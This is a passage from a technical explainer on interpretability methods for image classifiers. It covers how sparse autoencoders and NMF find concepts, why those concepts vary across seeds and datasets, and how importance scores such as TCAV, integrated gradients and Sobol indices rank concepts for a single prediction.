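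Non-negative coefficients also have a drawback. If a network represents light from the left and light from the right as opposite directions, an SAE needs a separate concept vector for each, because it can't give one vector a negative coefficient. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel and colleagues) avoids this by allowing negative coefficients within small groups of vectors. The reader of an explanation then has to interpret a position within the group, because a coefficient is no longer simply the amount of one pattern.

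In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured cancellation on DINOv2 with a score that increases when concepts with opposing directions are often active together. The score was about 136 for a TopK SAE and 243 for a JumpReLU SAE, but only 0.005 for semi-NMF, which, like the SAEs, combines signed concept vectors with non-negative coefficients. The score has no fixed scale and depends on the size of the coefficients, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, the large gap suggests that signed vectors allow cancellation but don't necessarily cause it.

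### Where the zero point lies

If all NMF coefficients are set to zero, the reconstructed activation is zero in every entry. After a ReLU, that would mean no unit in the layer responds to the image, which is unlikely for a photograph. An SAE with all its coefficients at zero returns its bias b. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* initializes b to the geometric median of the data, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* initializes it to the mean, so in both cases b starts at a typical activation.

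The zero point affects how much the concepts have to explain. Suppose b is (3, 1), a patch has the activation (5, 1), and the logit is the sum of the two entries. The logit is then 6 for the patch and 4 for b. NMF's concepts have to account for all 6, while the SAE's concepts only have to account for the difference of 2. A wheel that accounts for 2 could therefore seem to contribute a third of the score under NMF and the whole difference under the SAE.

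Training can move b away from its initial value. If b is used only in the decoder, the squared error is lowest when b equals the average activation minus the average contribution of the concepts. That average contribution need not be zero, so removing every concept leaves b, which only approximates the average activation. The analyst can check how close the two are by comparing them directly or by comparing the class scores they produce.

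An average activation isn't neutral either. A mixture of typical patches from dogs, vans and churches may not resemble any real patch, and the classifier may still score some classes higher than others when given that mixture.

If nearly every patch in the dataset has some property to the same degree, the SAE can also store that property in the bias b without using a concept vector. PCA lost the dog's head in a similar way when it subtracted the average.

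### Separating the sign from the choice of images

The sign of the activations and the choice of images can vary separately, as these combinations show:

| | Images of one class | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative activations | CRAFT on ResNet50 | Gorton's SAEs on InceptionV1 |
| Signed activations | Possible with semi-NMF on a vision transformer | SAEs and semi-NMF on DINOv2 |

InceptionV1 applies a ReLU after its convolutions, so its activations did not require signed concept vectors. Gorton's SAEs learned them anyway, and Gorton had to leave out each concept's negative weights when measuring how strongly it relied on one branch of a layer. Cancellation is therefore possible even when every activation is non-negative, because it depends on the signs of the weights in the concept vectors.

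Convex NMF is stricter than semi-NMF and builds each concept vector as a weighted average of activations from the data. Fel and colleagues fitted both to DINOv2 activations from all of ImageNet, using gradient descent to process the data in batches. The main drawback was lower accuracy. With 2,000 concepts, semi-NMF reconstructed 67% of the variance of the activations and convex NMF 55%, compared with 90% for a TopK SAE. An analyst could also apply either form of NMF to the images of one class.

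### Different concepts from the same data

An SAE's matrices start as random numbers that depend on a number called the seed. Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE on the same data with four different seeds. They paired each concept vector from one run with a vector from another, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. This average was only 0.54 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2, but 0.71 for an SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The team saw similar results when they changed 5% or 10% of the dataset.

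Fel and colleagues take a score around 0.5 as a sign that about half of the concepts reappear in a new run. But the average could also be around 0.5 if every vector changed moderately. In an example for the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had a best match of only 0.58 in another. So even an important concept in the explanation of a rabbit photograph could depend on the seed.

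Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, looked at individual concepts, which they call features, in language models. They counted a concept as shared between two SAEs if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, which supports the idea that some concepts survive and others don't. The shares were low:

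- In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 concept vectors, the two SAEs shared 30% of their concepts.
- In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 concept vectors, they shared 42%.

When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on Pythia with nine different seeds, about 35% of the concepts in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An analyst therefore can't use a concept's clear meaning as evidence that it would appear again with another seed.

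Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger values of K reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty again shared more concepts than TopK SAEs. This agreement with Fel and colleagues is useful because they studied vision models and used a different measure.

More data also helps, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much is enough. In one language model, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the concepts met their strict matching rule. With 50 million, 29% did. A vision SAE may likewise reconstruct activations well long before its concepts stop changing.

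#### How much the unstable concepts matter

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2. On average, a concept had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though most concepts reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. This 75% average is higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model with a smaller dictionary, and they required only the decoder vectors to match.

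They then removed concepts from the reconstructions, taking out four unstable concepts for every stable one to compensate for unstable concepts being active less often. Removing the stable concepts still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. If this also holds for image classifiers, the concepts with the largest effect on a prediction will often be stable, though the rabbit example shows that there can be exceptions.

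The unstable vectors from different runs also occupied similar regions of activation space, and the SAEs seemed to divide the same region in different ways. Work on InceptionV1 suggests how this could happen in vision. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues found that the network's curve detectors, including those that Gorton studied, all read from one continuous set of activations that covers curves of different orientations. A standard SAE has to approximate such a set with separate vectors. One run might place them at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and another at 20, 65 and 110. The vectors would not match well, even though both runs had found the same family of curves.

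This suggests comparing groups of related concepts across runs, as well as single concepts, when explaining a prediction. If a concept disappears with a new seed but a group of similar concepts replaces it, "curved edges" may be a safer description than the orientation of one vector.

### Keeping concept vectors close to the data

In a standard SAE, a concept vector can point in any direction. Fel and colleagues argue that the vectors can therefore drift away from the data and keep traces of their random starting values. Their archetypal SAE restricts each concept vector to the convex hull of the activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, a concept vector could be 60% of one activation plus 40% of another. Convex NMF builds its vectors the same way, but the archetypal constraint can be added to a TopK SAE, which keeps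 its fast encoder.

Averaging over 250 million activations would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first summarised the data with 32,000 k-means cluster centres. The SAE learns to build each concept vector as a mixture of these centres. Because each centre is an average, the mixtures can't reach the most extreme activations. The relaxed version therefore adds a small learned correction, of limited length, to each concept vector.

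On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Variance reconstructed | Similarity between runs | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

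The relaxed archetypal SAE was nearly as accurate as the TopK SAE and as stable as the NMF variants. (The stability scores for NMF and k-means on convolutional networks in the 2023 comparison are on a different scale, where lower is better.)

It is less clear that the convex hull produced the stability. Semi-NMF was almost as stable, although it doesn't restrict its vectors to the hull. Fel and colleagues also standardised the activations, which normally centres them on zero. Zero then lies inside the hull, and so does a short enough vector in any direction. Because a large coefficient can compensate for a short vector, the restriction doesn't completely rule out any direction.

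Archetypal SAEs may agree more across runs partly because of where they start. In the published code, each concept vector starts at one of the cluster centres. If the runs used the same centres, they started with the same dictionary, whereas standard SAEs start with different random ones. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about a study that matched concepts between neighbouring layers of a language model, because all the study's SAEs had the same seed. A fairer test would give each archetypal SAE its own cluster centres, or start the standard SAEs from a shared set of activations.

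The last column of the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each concept vector and the nearest real activation, so a low value means that the concepts resemble complete activations. That is useful if the goal is realistic vectors, but it may favour mixtures over separate parts. For example, if wheels always appear together with other patterns, a vector for "wheel" alone will not closely resemble any activation.

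A test with known answers gives better support for the method. Fel and colleagues made images by combining four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each object had a concept that indicated its presence. Across twelve datasets on DINOv2, average accuracy was 81% for the TopK SAE, 83% for semi-NMF and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The datasets had between 9 and 20 possible objects, so a concept that was never active would score between 56% and 80%. The TopK SAE's 81% is therefore weak, and the relaxed archetypal SAE's improvement over it is larger than it looks. But the test used small dictionaries with one concept per object, and a dictionary with thousands of concepts may behave differently.

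Another approach combines several ordinary training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected concepts from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the concepts that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one and was more stable. The method requires more training runs but no assumption about the shape of the data.

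### What each encoder can detect

The choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK also affects which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur and colleagues studied the region of activation space where each coefficient is positive. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region lies on one side of a flat boundary, so a concept can have its own coefficient only if such a boundary separates it from all the others. TopK compares concepts with each other, which allows more flexible regions, but it relies on concepts differing in direction and needing the same number of vectors.

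Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial data. In the first experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in two dimensions, and no straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the rest. They used the F1 score to measure how well a coefficient identified a cluster. The score is 1 if the coefficient is active for all of the cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU coefficients scored 1 for a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but below about 0.5 for one that it couldn't. TopK had mediocre scores for both.

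The second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK reconstructed a cluster well, with an error below 20% of its variance, only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more vectors for more complex clusters. The experiment did not include BatchTopK, but its flexible number of active concepts should reduce TopK's problem with complex clusters.

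Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both cases. It measures the distance between an activation and a learned reference point for each concept, then converts these distances into non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. Because its coefficients always have the same total, they show how concepts compare within a patch but not whether all of them are weak or strong.

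On DINOv2, SpaDE found concepts that perfectly identified some of the ten classes, including English springers and gas pumps. This test used class labels as the correct answers, so concepts that belong to a single class score higher. A wheel concept active for both cars and lorries would score low, although such shared concepts are a main reason for building a model-wide dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE can also divide a concept too finely.

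These results limit what an analyst can conclude from a missing concept. If a TopK SAE has no concept for the jeans in the chain saw photograph, the network may still represent them in a form a different encoder would detect.

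## How the choice of images decides which concepts can be found

The jeans in the chain saw photograph might lack a concept vector because of the encoder or because of the choice of images. To isolate the effect of the images, the first examples below all use NMF with two concepts and differ only in the dataset.

### Patterns that always occur together

Suppose an activation has three entries, and the network represents "wheel" as (1, 0, 0) and "yellow" as (0, 1, 0). If both are always equally strong in school buses, every school-bus activation is a multiple of (1, 1, 0). NMF can fit these activations exactly with wheel and yellow, with (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), or with (1, 1, 0) and any other vector. School-bus photographs therefore provide no basis for choosing between these pairs, however many are used.

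If the images also include bicycles, with the activation (1, 0, 0), and lemons, with the activation (0, 1, 0), the two concepts can be separated. Because NMF can't subtract yellow from a bicycle, one vector has to be a multiple of (1, 0, 0). For the same reason, the lemons require the other vector to be a multiple of (0, 1, 0). The school bus is then the sum of the two, so an explanation of a school-bus photograph can give wheel and yellow separate coefficients.

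Both additions are necessary. With only buses and bicycles, NMF still has to include "wheel", but (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) all work as the second vector. If NMF returned (1, 1, 0), an analyst would probably name it "school bus" and would not learn that colour was part of it.

Variation within the class helps to some extent. If some buses have the activation (2, 1, 0) and others (1, 2, 0), a single combined vector no longer fits them all. But those two activations could serve as the concept vectors, so the concepts would be "mostly wheel" and "mostly yellow". Small crops help more, as in the earlier example with lettering, but they can't separate patterns that occupy the same place, such as the colour of a metal panel and its smooth surface.

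Images of other classes matter less for finding patterns that appear in only some images of a class. Fel and colleagues could distinguish the flower, slices, stacks and spotted skin of zucchini using only zucchini images, presumably because few photographs show all of them.

Wheel and yellow also appear as shared concepts in a real model. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 concept vectors on patch activations from all of ImageNet. They found a wheel concept in a late layer and a yellow concept in an early layer. Several classes used each concept, and both contributed to the school-bus logit (4.3% of it came from yellow in their example). Because the two concepts come from different layers, the example doesn't show that one dictionary separated them at a single layer. The result also may not carry over fully to ordinary classifiers, because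 these networks were designed to use the SAE's reconstruction in the prediction.

### When the data allow only one answer

Statisticians call a set of concepts identifiable if the data allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the concepts. Squires and Ravikumar give conditions for this, adapted from earlier work on dictionary learning. If each activation contains at most s concepts, two things have to hold:

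- Every combination of s concepts occurs in the data, with coefficients that vary freely.
- The dictionary's spark is greater than 2s. The spark is the smallest number of concept vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

A dictionary with wheel, yellow and a combined bus vector (1, 1, 0) has a spark of 3, because the bus vector is the sum of the other two. With s = 2, the spark would have to be at least 5, so the dictionary fails. It gives a school bus two valid descriptions, "bus" and "wheel plus yellow". Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce a high spark. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training, using lower bounds because the exact value takes too much computation.

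The school-bus class fails the condition on the data because its images never show a wheel without yellow. Strictly speaking, ImageNet fails it too, because there are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 concepts out of 10,000 and ImageNet has only about 250 million patches. A broader dataset can come closer to meeting the condition but can't meet it for a large dictionary.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a less demanding condition on the data. When two activations are drawn at random, every concept must have some chance of being the only one they share. For every pair of concepts, there must also be some chance that the first activation contains one, the second contains the other, and the two activations share no concepts.

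The toy dataset meets this condition. A bus and a bicycle share only the wheel, a bus and a lemon share only yellow, and a bicycle and a lemon share nothing. Without the lemons, any two activations that share yellow also share the wheel, so the condition fails for yellow, the same concept that NMF could not identify. The condition also fails for a narrow concept that never occurs without a broader one. For example, two activations that share "spoked wheel" always also share "wheel".

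Besides diverse combinations, Nelson and colleagues require a low reconstruction error, enough samples, and concepts that point in sufficiently different directions when they occur together.

They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well and still activate different concepts for the same input. One encoder could represent a school bus as "bus" and another as "wheel" plus "yellow", even though both use the same three vectors. Per-class sets normally avoid this problem because 25 concept vectors in a layer with 2,048 entries tend to be linearly independent. Once the vectors are fixed, non-negative least squares then gives exactly one set of coefficients for each photograph, although the vectors may still mix wheel and yellow.

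### Why sparsity can favour a combined concept

Adding images of bicycles and lemons eliminated the combined bus concept for NMF because the dictionary was limited to two vectors. With a third vector and a sparsity penalty, NMF can find the combined concept again.

Suppose all concept vectors have length 1. Rebuilding the school bus (1, 1, 0) from wheel and yellow takes two coefficients of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A combined vector (0.71, 0.71, 0) needs only one coefficient of about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours a dictionary with all three vectors. In a TopK SAE with K = 1, wheel and yellow can't both be active, so the combined vector removes a large error. With K = 2, it brings no improvement for this activation. Real patches contain many patterns, though, so merging two of them can free one of the K active vectors for another pattern.

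In the dictionary with three vectors, the wheel coefficient is now zero for school buses because the bus vector already includes the wheel. Researchers call this absorption. The wheel concept still responds to bicycles, so an analyst could mistake it for a general wheel concept. If it is inactive for a school-bus photograph, the analyst can't conclude that the network failed to represent the wheels.

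Feature splitting is a related effect of dictionary size. A small dictionary may have one wheel concept, while a larger one has separate concepts for bus wheels, bicycle wheels and car wheels. A model-wide dictionary can therefore have concepts almost as specific as those of per-class sets. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the network may treat these wheels differently.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show both effects in text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 concept vectors, on 90 million texts. One broad concept covered inputs beginning with "a". The table gives the share of inputs for which the concepts were active:

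| Inputs beginning with | "a" concept, 512 vectors | "a" concept, 2,048 vectors | Separate concept, 2,048 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" | 96% | 24% | 87% |
| "ah" | 100% | 100% | None |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% | 78% |

In the larger dictionary, the "a" concept was missing for most inputs that had their own concept. The vector for "ab" contained part of the direction for "a", much as the bus vector contains the wheel.

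The broad concept returned in the largest dictionaries. Peng and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which representations consist of fixed basic concepts, but their main experiment also raised K from 32 for the smallest SAEs to 128 for the largest. When they gave the small SAEs the larger K, the broad concept no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. This suggests that the splitting came mainly from too small a K, as in the toy example. An analyst who suspects absorption could therefore try a larger K before training a larger dictionary.

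Most concepts did not split. About 70% of the vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 concepts had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.

Even when the broad and the narrow concept are both found, their vectors and coefficients are not fully determined. Let w be the vector for "wheel" and s the vector for "spoked wheel", and suppose that spokes never occur without a wheel. A patch with activation 2w + s can also be written as 3w + (s − w). A dictionary with the vectors w and s − w therefore fits every patch as well as one with w and s, and the same concepts are active in the same patches. But the wheel coefficient for this patch is 2 with the original dictionary and 3 with the other. The coefficients are therefore reliable evidence that a wheel is present, but not of how much of the activation it accounts for.

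### A separate wheel vector for every class

Extracting concepts class by class produces separate wheel vectors for school buses, bicycles, tractors and other vehicles. At 25 concepts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes have 25,000 vectors in total, or about 12 for each of the 2,048 entries in ResNet50's last layer. An SAE with 16,384 concepts on the same layer would have 8 per entry, but all classes would share them.

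The duplicates are rarely exact copies. The wheel concept for buses may include some yellow bodywork, and the one for bicycles may include part of the frame. Their coefficients also have different scales, because doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients doesn't change the NMF fit. A wheel coefficient of 3 for a bus and 2 for a bicycle therefore doesn't mean that the wheel concept is more strongly present in the bus.

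Putting all 25,000 vectors into one dictionary would not solve this. If two wheel vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, the dictionary's spark would be 2, which is too low for identifiability even when each activation contains only one concept. If they pointed in nearly the same direction, a small change in the activation could move the coefficient from the bus wheel to the tractor wheel, changing the explanation even though the network's computation had hardly changed.

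#### Merging the sets after extraction

An alternative is to merge similar concepts from different classes. Huang and colleagues had clustered per-class concepts in 2022 to help people browse them. Jain (2023), in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, used the clusters to build one set of concepts for all classes. The aim was to train a new classifier that first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the label. Such classifiers normally need people to annotate the concepts in every training image, and ACEM generates these annotations automatically:

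1. It runs ACE's segmentation and clustering on each class, but without importance scores, because the classifier doesn't exist yet.
2. It treats each concept as a sphere in activation space. The centre is the average of the concept's segments, and the radius reaches the furthest one.
3. It runs k-means on the centres from all classes. The number of clusters is the desired number of shared concepts.
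4. It segments each training image and checks which segments fall inside the spheres of the image's own class. The matching concepts become the image's annotations.

Merging can't split a vector that already mixes two patterns. In the toy example, the bus, bicycle and lemon classes have the centres (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With two clusters, k-means groups the bus with either the bicycle or the lemon. If it groups the bus with the bicycle, the shared "wheel" concept becomes (1, 0.5, 0), which is half as yellow as a bus. NMF on all three classes together would have returned wheel and yellow separately. Step 4 checks only concepts from the image's own class, so if ACE missed wheels in pictures of tractors, no tractor gets the annotation "wheel".

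Jain tested ACEM on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 5, with their sum as the label. Its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 92.8% for a similar network without concepts and 95.3% for the same design with correct concept annotations. On photographs of 200 bird species, ACEM was less accurate than the network without concepts. Jain suggests that the segments produced many background concepts, such as forest and sea. For example, one albatross photograph had a concept for water.

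The good result on digits doesn't necessarily show that the merged concepts were good. ACEM represents each concept with a vector, which can carry additional information about the image. A simpler classifier that reduced each concept to a single value was 73.5% accurate with the automatic annotations and 93.1% accurate with the correct ones. Jain also didn't compare merged concepts with unmerged ones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of merging.

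### Patterns that are rare in the whole dataset

Using images from more classes can separate patterns that always occur together in one class, but it also makes many patterns rarer. Suppose 10% of school-bus photographs show an extended stop sign on the side of the bus, and no photographs from other classes do. In a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes, the sign appears in only 0.01% of all photographs.

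The same number of photographs contain the sign in both cases, but they contribute more to the average loss for the class than for the whole dataset. If a concept vector for the sign lowers the squared error by 1 in each of these photographs, it lowers the average by 0.1 for the class and by 0.0001 for the whole dataset. If a common texture appears in 5% of all photographs and its vector lowers the error by 0.01 in each, that vector lowers the dataset average by 0.0005, five times as much as the sign's. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training on the whole dataset favours the texture. If the texture is equally common among school buses, training on the class favours the sign, whose vector lowers the class average 200 times as much as the texture's.

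The sign's share is even smaller when the SAE learns from patches. If 128 ImageNet photographs showed the sign, and it covered 4 of the 196 patches in each, then 512 of the about 250 million activations in one pass over the data would come from patches with the sign. A vector that responded only to the sign would be active about 20 times in every 10 million activations. It would not count as dead under the usual test, but it would receive very little training signal.

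#### How much a larger dictionary helps

A model-wide dictionary with 16,384 vectors has about 16 per ImageNet class, fewer than CRAFT's 25. Its capacity is greater than this comparison suggests, because a single vector for wheels can replace dozens of per-class ones and leave room for rarer patterns.

Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary of m vectors recovers every concept whose prevalence is at least C × T(m). A concept's prevalence is the share of activations in which it occurs, T(m) is the total prevalence of all concepts except the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The proof assumes a suitable K and data in which no concept always accompanies another, although a second version covers broad and narrow concepts.

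How much a larger dictionary helps depends on how quickly prevalence falls with rank. If prevalence at rank i is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so a concept 1,000 times rarer needs a dictionary 1,000 times larger. As a rough comparison, a dictionary of 25 vectors would have to grow to 25,000, the same number as in the combined per-class sets. If prevalence falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/i^1.5, the dictionary would have to be a million times larger.

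These figures come from a guarantee, so they may be far too pessimistic. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees. In their text experiments, larger dictionaries kept about as many broad concepts as small ones and added many narrow ones. Concepts for places, species and word beginnings were on average most accurate with 65,536 or 131,072 vectors, at every level from broad to narrow. These SAEs also had the largest K, which may explain part of their higher accuracy.

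A pattern that is too rare to get its own vector may share one with other patterns. In a text SAE with 4,096 vectors, one concept responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The SAE with 131,072 vectors had separate concepts for them. In an image classifier, the stop sign could likewise share a concept with other red signs, which would make the stop sign's own contribution to the prediction hard to see.

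Images from one class and images from the whole dataset are therefore useful for finding different patterns. Some school buses have a stop sign and others don't, so images from that class are enough to separate the sign from the bus, and they give it a large weight. The analyst needs images from other classes to separate the yellow paint, because nearly all school buses have it. An analyst could start with a model-wide dictionary and, if it leaves a large remainder for a photograph, look for additional concepts in the remainders of that photograph's class. This would combine the contrast between classes with a larger weight for rare patterns, but it is a suggestion based on the loss and would need testing.

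### Training an SAE on narrower data

Peng and colleagues also tested how much an SAE's concepts depend on its training data. They split their text collection in two ways, once by separating the datasets built from Wikipedia from all the others and once at random. They trained SAEs with the same architecture (16,384 vectors, K = 64) on each part and compared them with each other and with an SAE trained on the full collection.

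Between 26% and 59% of the concept vectors in one SAE matched one in another, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For PCA, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Concepts that were common in both sets of training texts were more likely to match, which fits the idea that each SAE first learns the most common patterns in its own data.

The choice of texts doesn't explain all the unmatched concepts, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds also disagree on many concepts. However, the full collection overlaps with each of its parts, which probably raises some of the matching rates. The results therefore show that a substantial set of concepts remains when the data changes, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many concepts the change adds or removes.

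The reasoning about co-occurrence and prevalence applies to any activations, so these effects should have the same direction in vision, but their size may differ. Wikipedia articles share most topics with other texts, whereas the images of one class leave out nearly everything that appears in the other 999. A dictionary trained on images of school buses would probably share fewer concepts with a model-wide one than these text SAEs share with each other. Image patches also differ from the embeddings in this experiment, each of which summarises a whole text.

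Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on ten ImageNet classes, which shows that training on a narrow set of images is feasible in vision. Measuring the effect of scope requires a matched comparison. An analyst could train SAEs on one class, ten related classes and all of ImageNet, keeping the size, K and number of training steps the same and using several seeds for each. The analyst could then use patterns with known locations, such as the stop sign on the bus, to check at which scope a concept appears and at which scope it becomes separate from the rest of the bus.

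## Scoring which concepts mattered for one image

A dictionary lets an analyst describe the chain saw photograph as a list of coefficients, for example a high one for blade and others for vegetation and jeans. An importance score estimates how much each concept affected the "chain saw" logit. Fel and colleagues compared eight such scores in 2023. Several agree at the network's last layer but can rank the same concepts differently at earlier layers.

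### Why a concept can be present without affecting the prediction

Extraction methods choose concept vectors that reconstruct activations well, and a classifier may ignore much of what an activation contains. This is easiest to see at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, where the logit is a weighted sum. If w holds the weights for one class and b is the constant, the logit of the reconstructed activation is:

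b + u₁(v₁·w) + u₂(v₂·w) + … + uₖ(vₖ·w)

The product vⱼ·w is the effect of one unit of concept j on the logit. Multiplying it by the coefficient uⱼ gives the concept's contribution.

Suppose the weights for "St Bernard" are (0, 2), the vector for "grass" is (3, 0) and the vector for "fur" is (0, 1). A photograph with 4 units of grass and 1 unit of fur has the activation (12, 1). Without the grass vector, the reconstruction would be only (0, 1). But grass contributes 4 × 0 = 0 to the "St Bernard" logit, while fur contributes 1 × 2 = 2.

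### Sensitivity and presence

ACE and ICE score concepts with TCAV, which is based on the directional derivative:

∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uⱼ

As before, g is the upper part of the network. A positive derivative means that adding a little of concept j would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive, so it describes the class rather than any one image. It also ignores the size of the derivative. If three images have derivatives of 0.01, 0.01 and −5, the score is 2/3, although the concept's average effect is negative. At the penultimate layer, the derivative is vⱼ·w for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

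The derivative for a single image is still a poor measure of what mattered in that image, because it measures sensitivity, meaning how much the logit would change if the image had more of a concept. Suppose a photograph of a police van has a coefficient of 0 for "police logo" and 2 for "wheel", and that one unit of "police logo" adds 5 to the logit and one unit of "wheel" adds 1. The derivative ranks the logo first, even though the photograph doesn't show one. Multiplying each coefficient by its derivative gives the concept's actual contribution, which is 0 × 5 = 0 for the logo and 2 × 1 = 2 for the wheel.

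A class-level score can mislead when applied to a single image. Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys were the most important concept for the class "basketball", ahead of the ball. They looked at 50 training images and saw a jersey in 48. For a photograph of a ball on an empty court, the class's ranking would still put jerseys first, though the image contains none.

TCAV finds concepts that matter for many images of a class. Ghorbani and colleagues divided 1,000 validation images into segments and assigned each segment to its most similar concept. When they removed the segments assigned to the five highest-ranked concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also removed concepts in random and reverse order for comparison. The results support the ranking as an average over images, but don't show that it is right for each image.

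### Scores that include the coefficient

Several other scores depend on how much of the concept the image contains:

- **Gradient times coefficient** multiplies the derivative by the coefficient: uⱼ × ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uⱼ.
- **Integrated gradients** also multiplies by the coefficient, but averages the derivative while all coefficients grow together from zero to their actual values: uⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂g(αuVᵀ)/∂uⱼ dα. Fel and colleagues approximated the integral with 30 points.
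- **Removal**, also called occlusion, sets one coefficient to zero and measures how far the logit falls: g(uVᵀ) − g(u′Vᵀ), where u′ is u with uⱼ = 0.
- **RISE** multiplies the other coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, leaves uⱼ unchanged, and averages the resulting logits.

CRAFT uses the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect the variation in its output. Let m be a mask with one random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and let Y = g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ) be the logit after each coefficient has been multiplied by its number. The index for concept j is:

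Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mⱼ)] / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, the method varies mⱼ while holding the numbers for all other concepts fixed, and measures the variance of the logit. It then averages this variance over many settings of the other numbers. Dividing this average by the total variance gives the share of the variation that involves concept j, alone or in combination with other concepts.

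The next table applies these scores to two small examples. The first is the police van, where the logit is 5u₁ + u₂ and the coefficients are 0 and 2. In the second, the logit is 4 × min(u₁ + u₂, 1) and both coefficients are 1. This logit is saturated because either concept alone brings it to its maximum of 4.

| Score | Police van: logo, wheel | Saturated logit: first, second concept |
|---|---|---|
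| Derivative | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times coefficient | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Removal | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| RISE | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Total Sobol index | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

In the first example, every score except the derivative ranks the wheel above the logo. RISE gives the logo a score of 1 because the wheel still produces some of the logit when the logo is kept. A RISE score is therefore useful for ranking concepts but doesn't measure a concept's contribution.

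In the second example, removing either concept changes nothing, because the other one keeps the logit at 4, but removing both lowers it to 0. An analyst who relied on removing one concept at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Integrated gradients divides the 4 equally between them. The Sobol indices are also positive, and they add up to more than 1 because each one includes the interaction between the two concepts.

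Sobol indices lose the sign of a concept's contribution. When the logit is a weighted sum, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. If the only two concepts contribute 3 and −3, each has an index of 0.5. For the chain saw photograph, a high index for "jeans" could mean that the concept raised the label's logit or lowered it.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV on 100,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet50V2 and five random seeds. When they removed or added concepts in order of importance, the logit changed faster with the Sobol order. The result also held for concepts from PCA and two other factorization methods. But TCAV is a weak baseline because it ignores the coefficients. The comparison doesn't show that Sobol indices are better than gradient times coefficient, which takes much less computation.

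### The penultimate layer

For the penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that some of these scores can't be improved on according to three tests:

- **Deletion** sets coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the most important concept, and records the logit after each step. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly.
- **Insertion** starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the most important concepts first. A good ranking makes the logit rise quickly.
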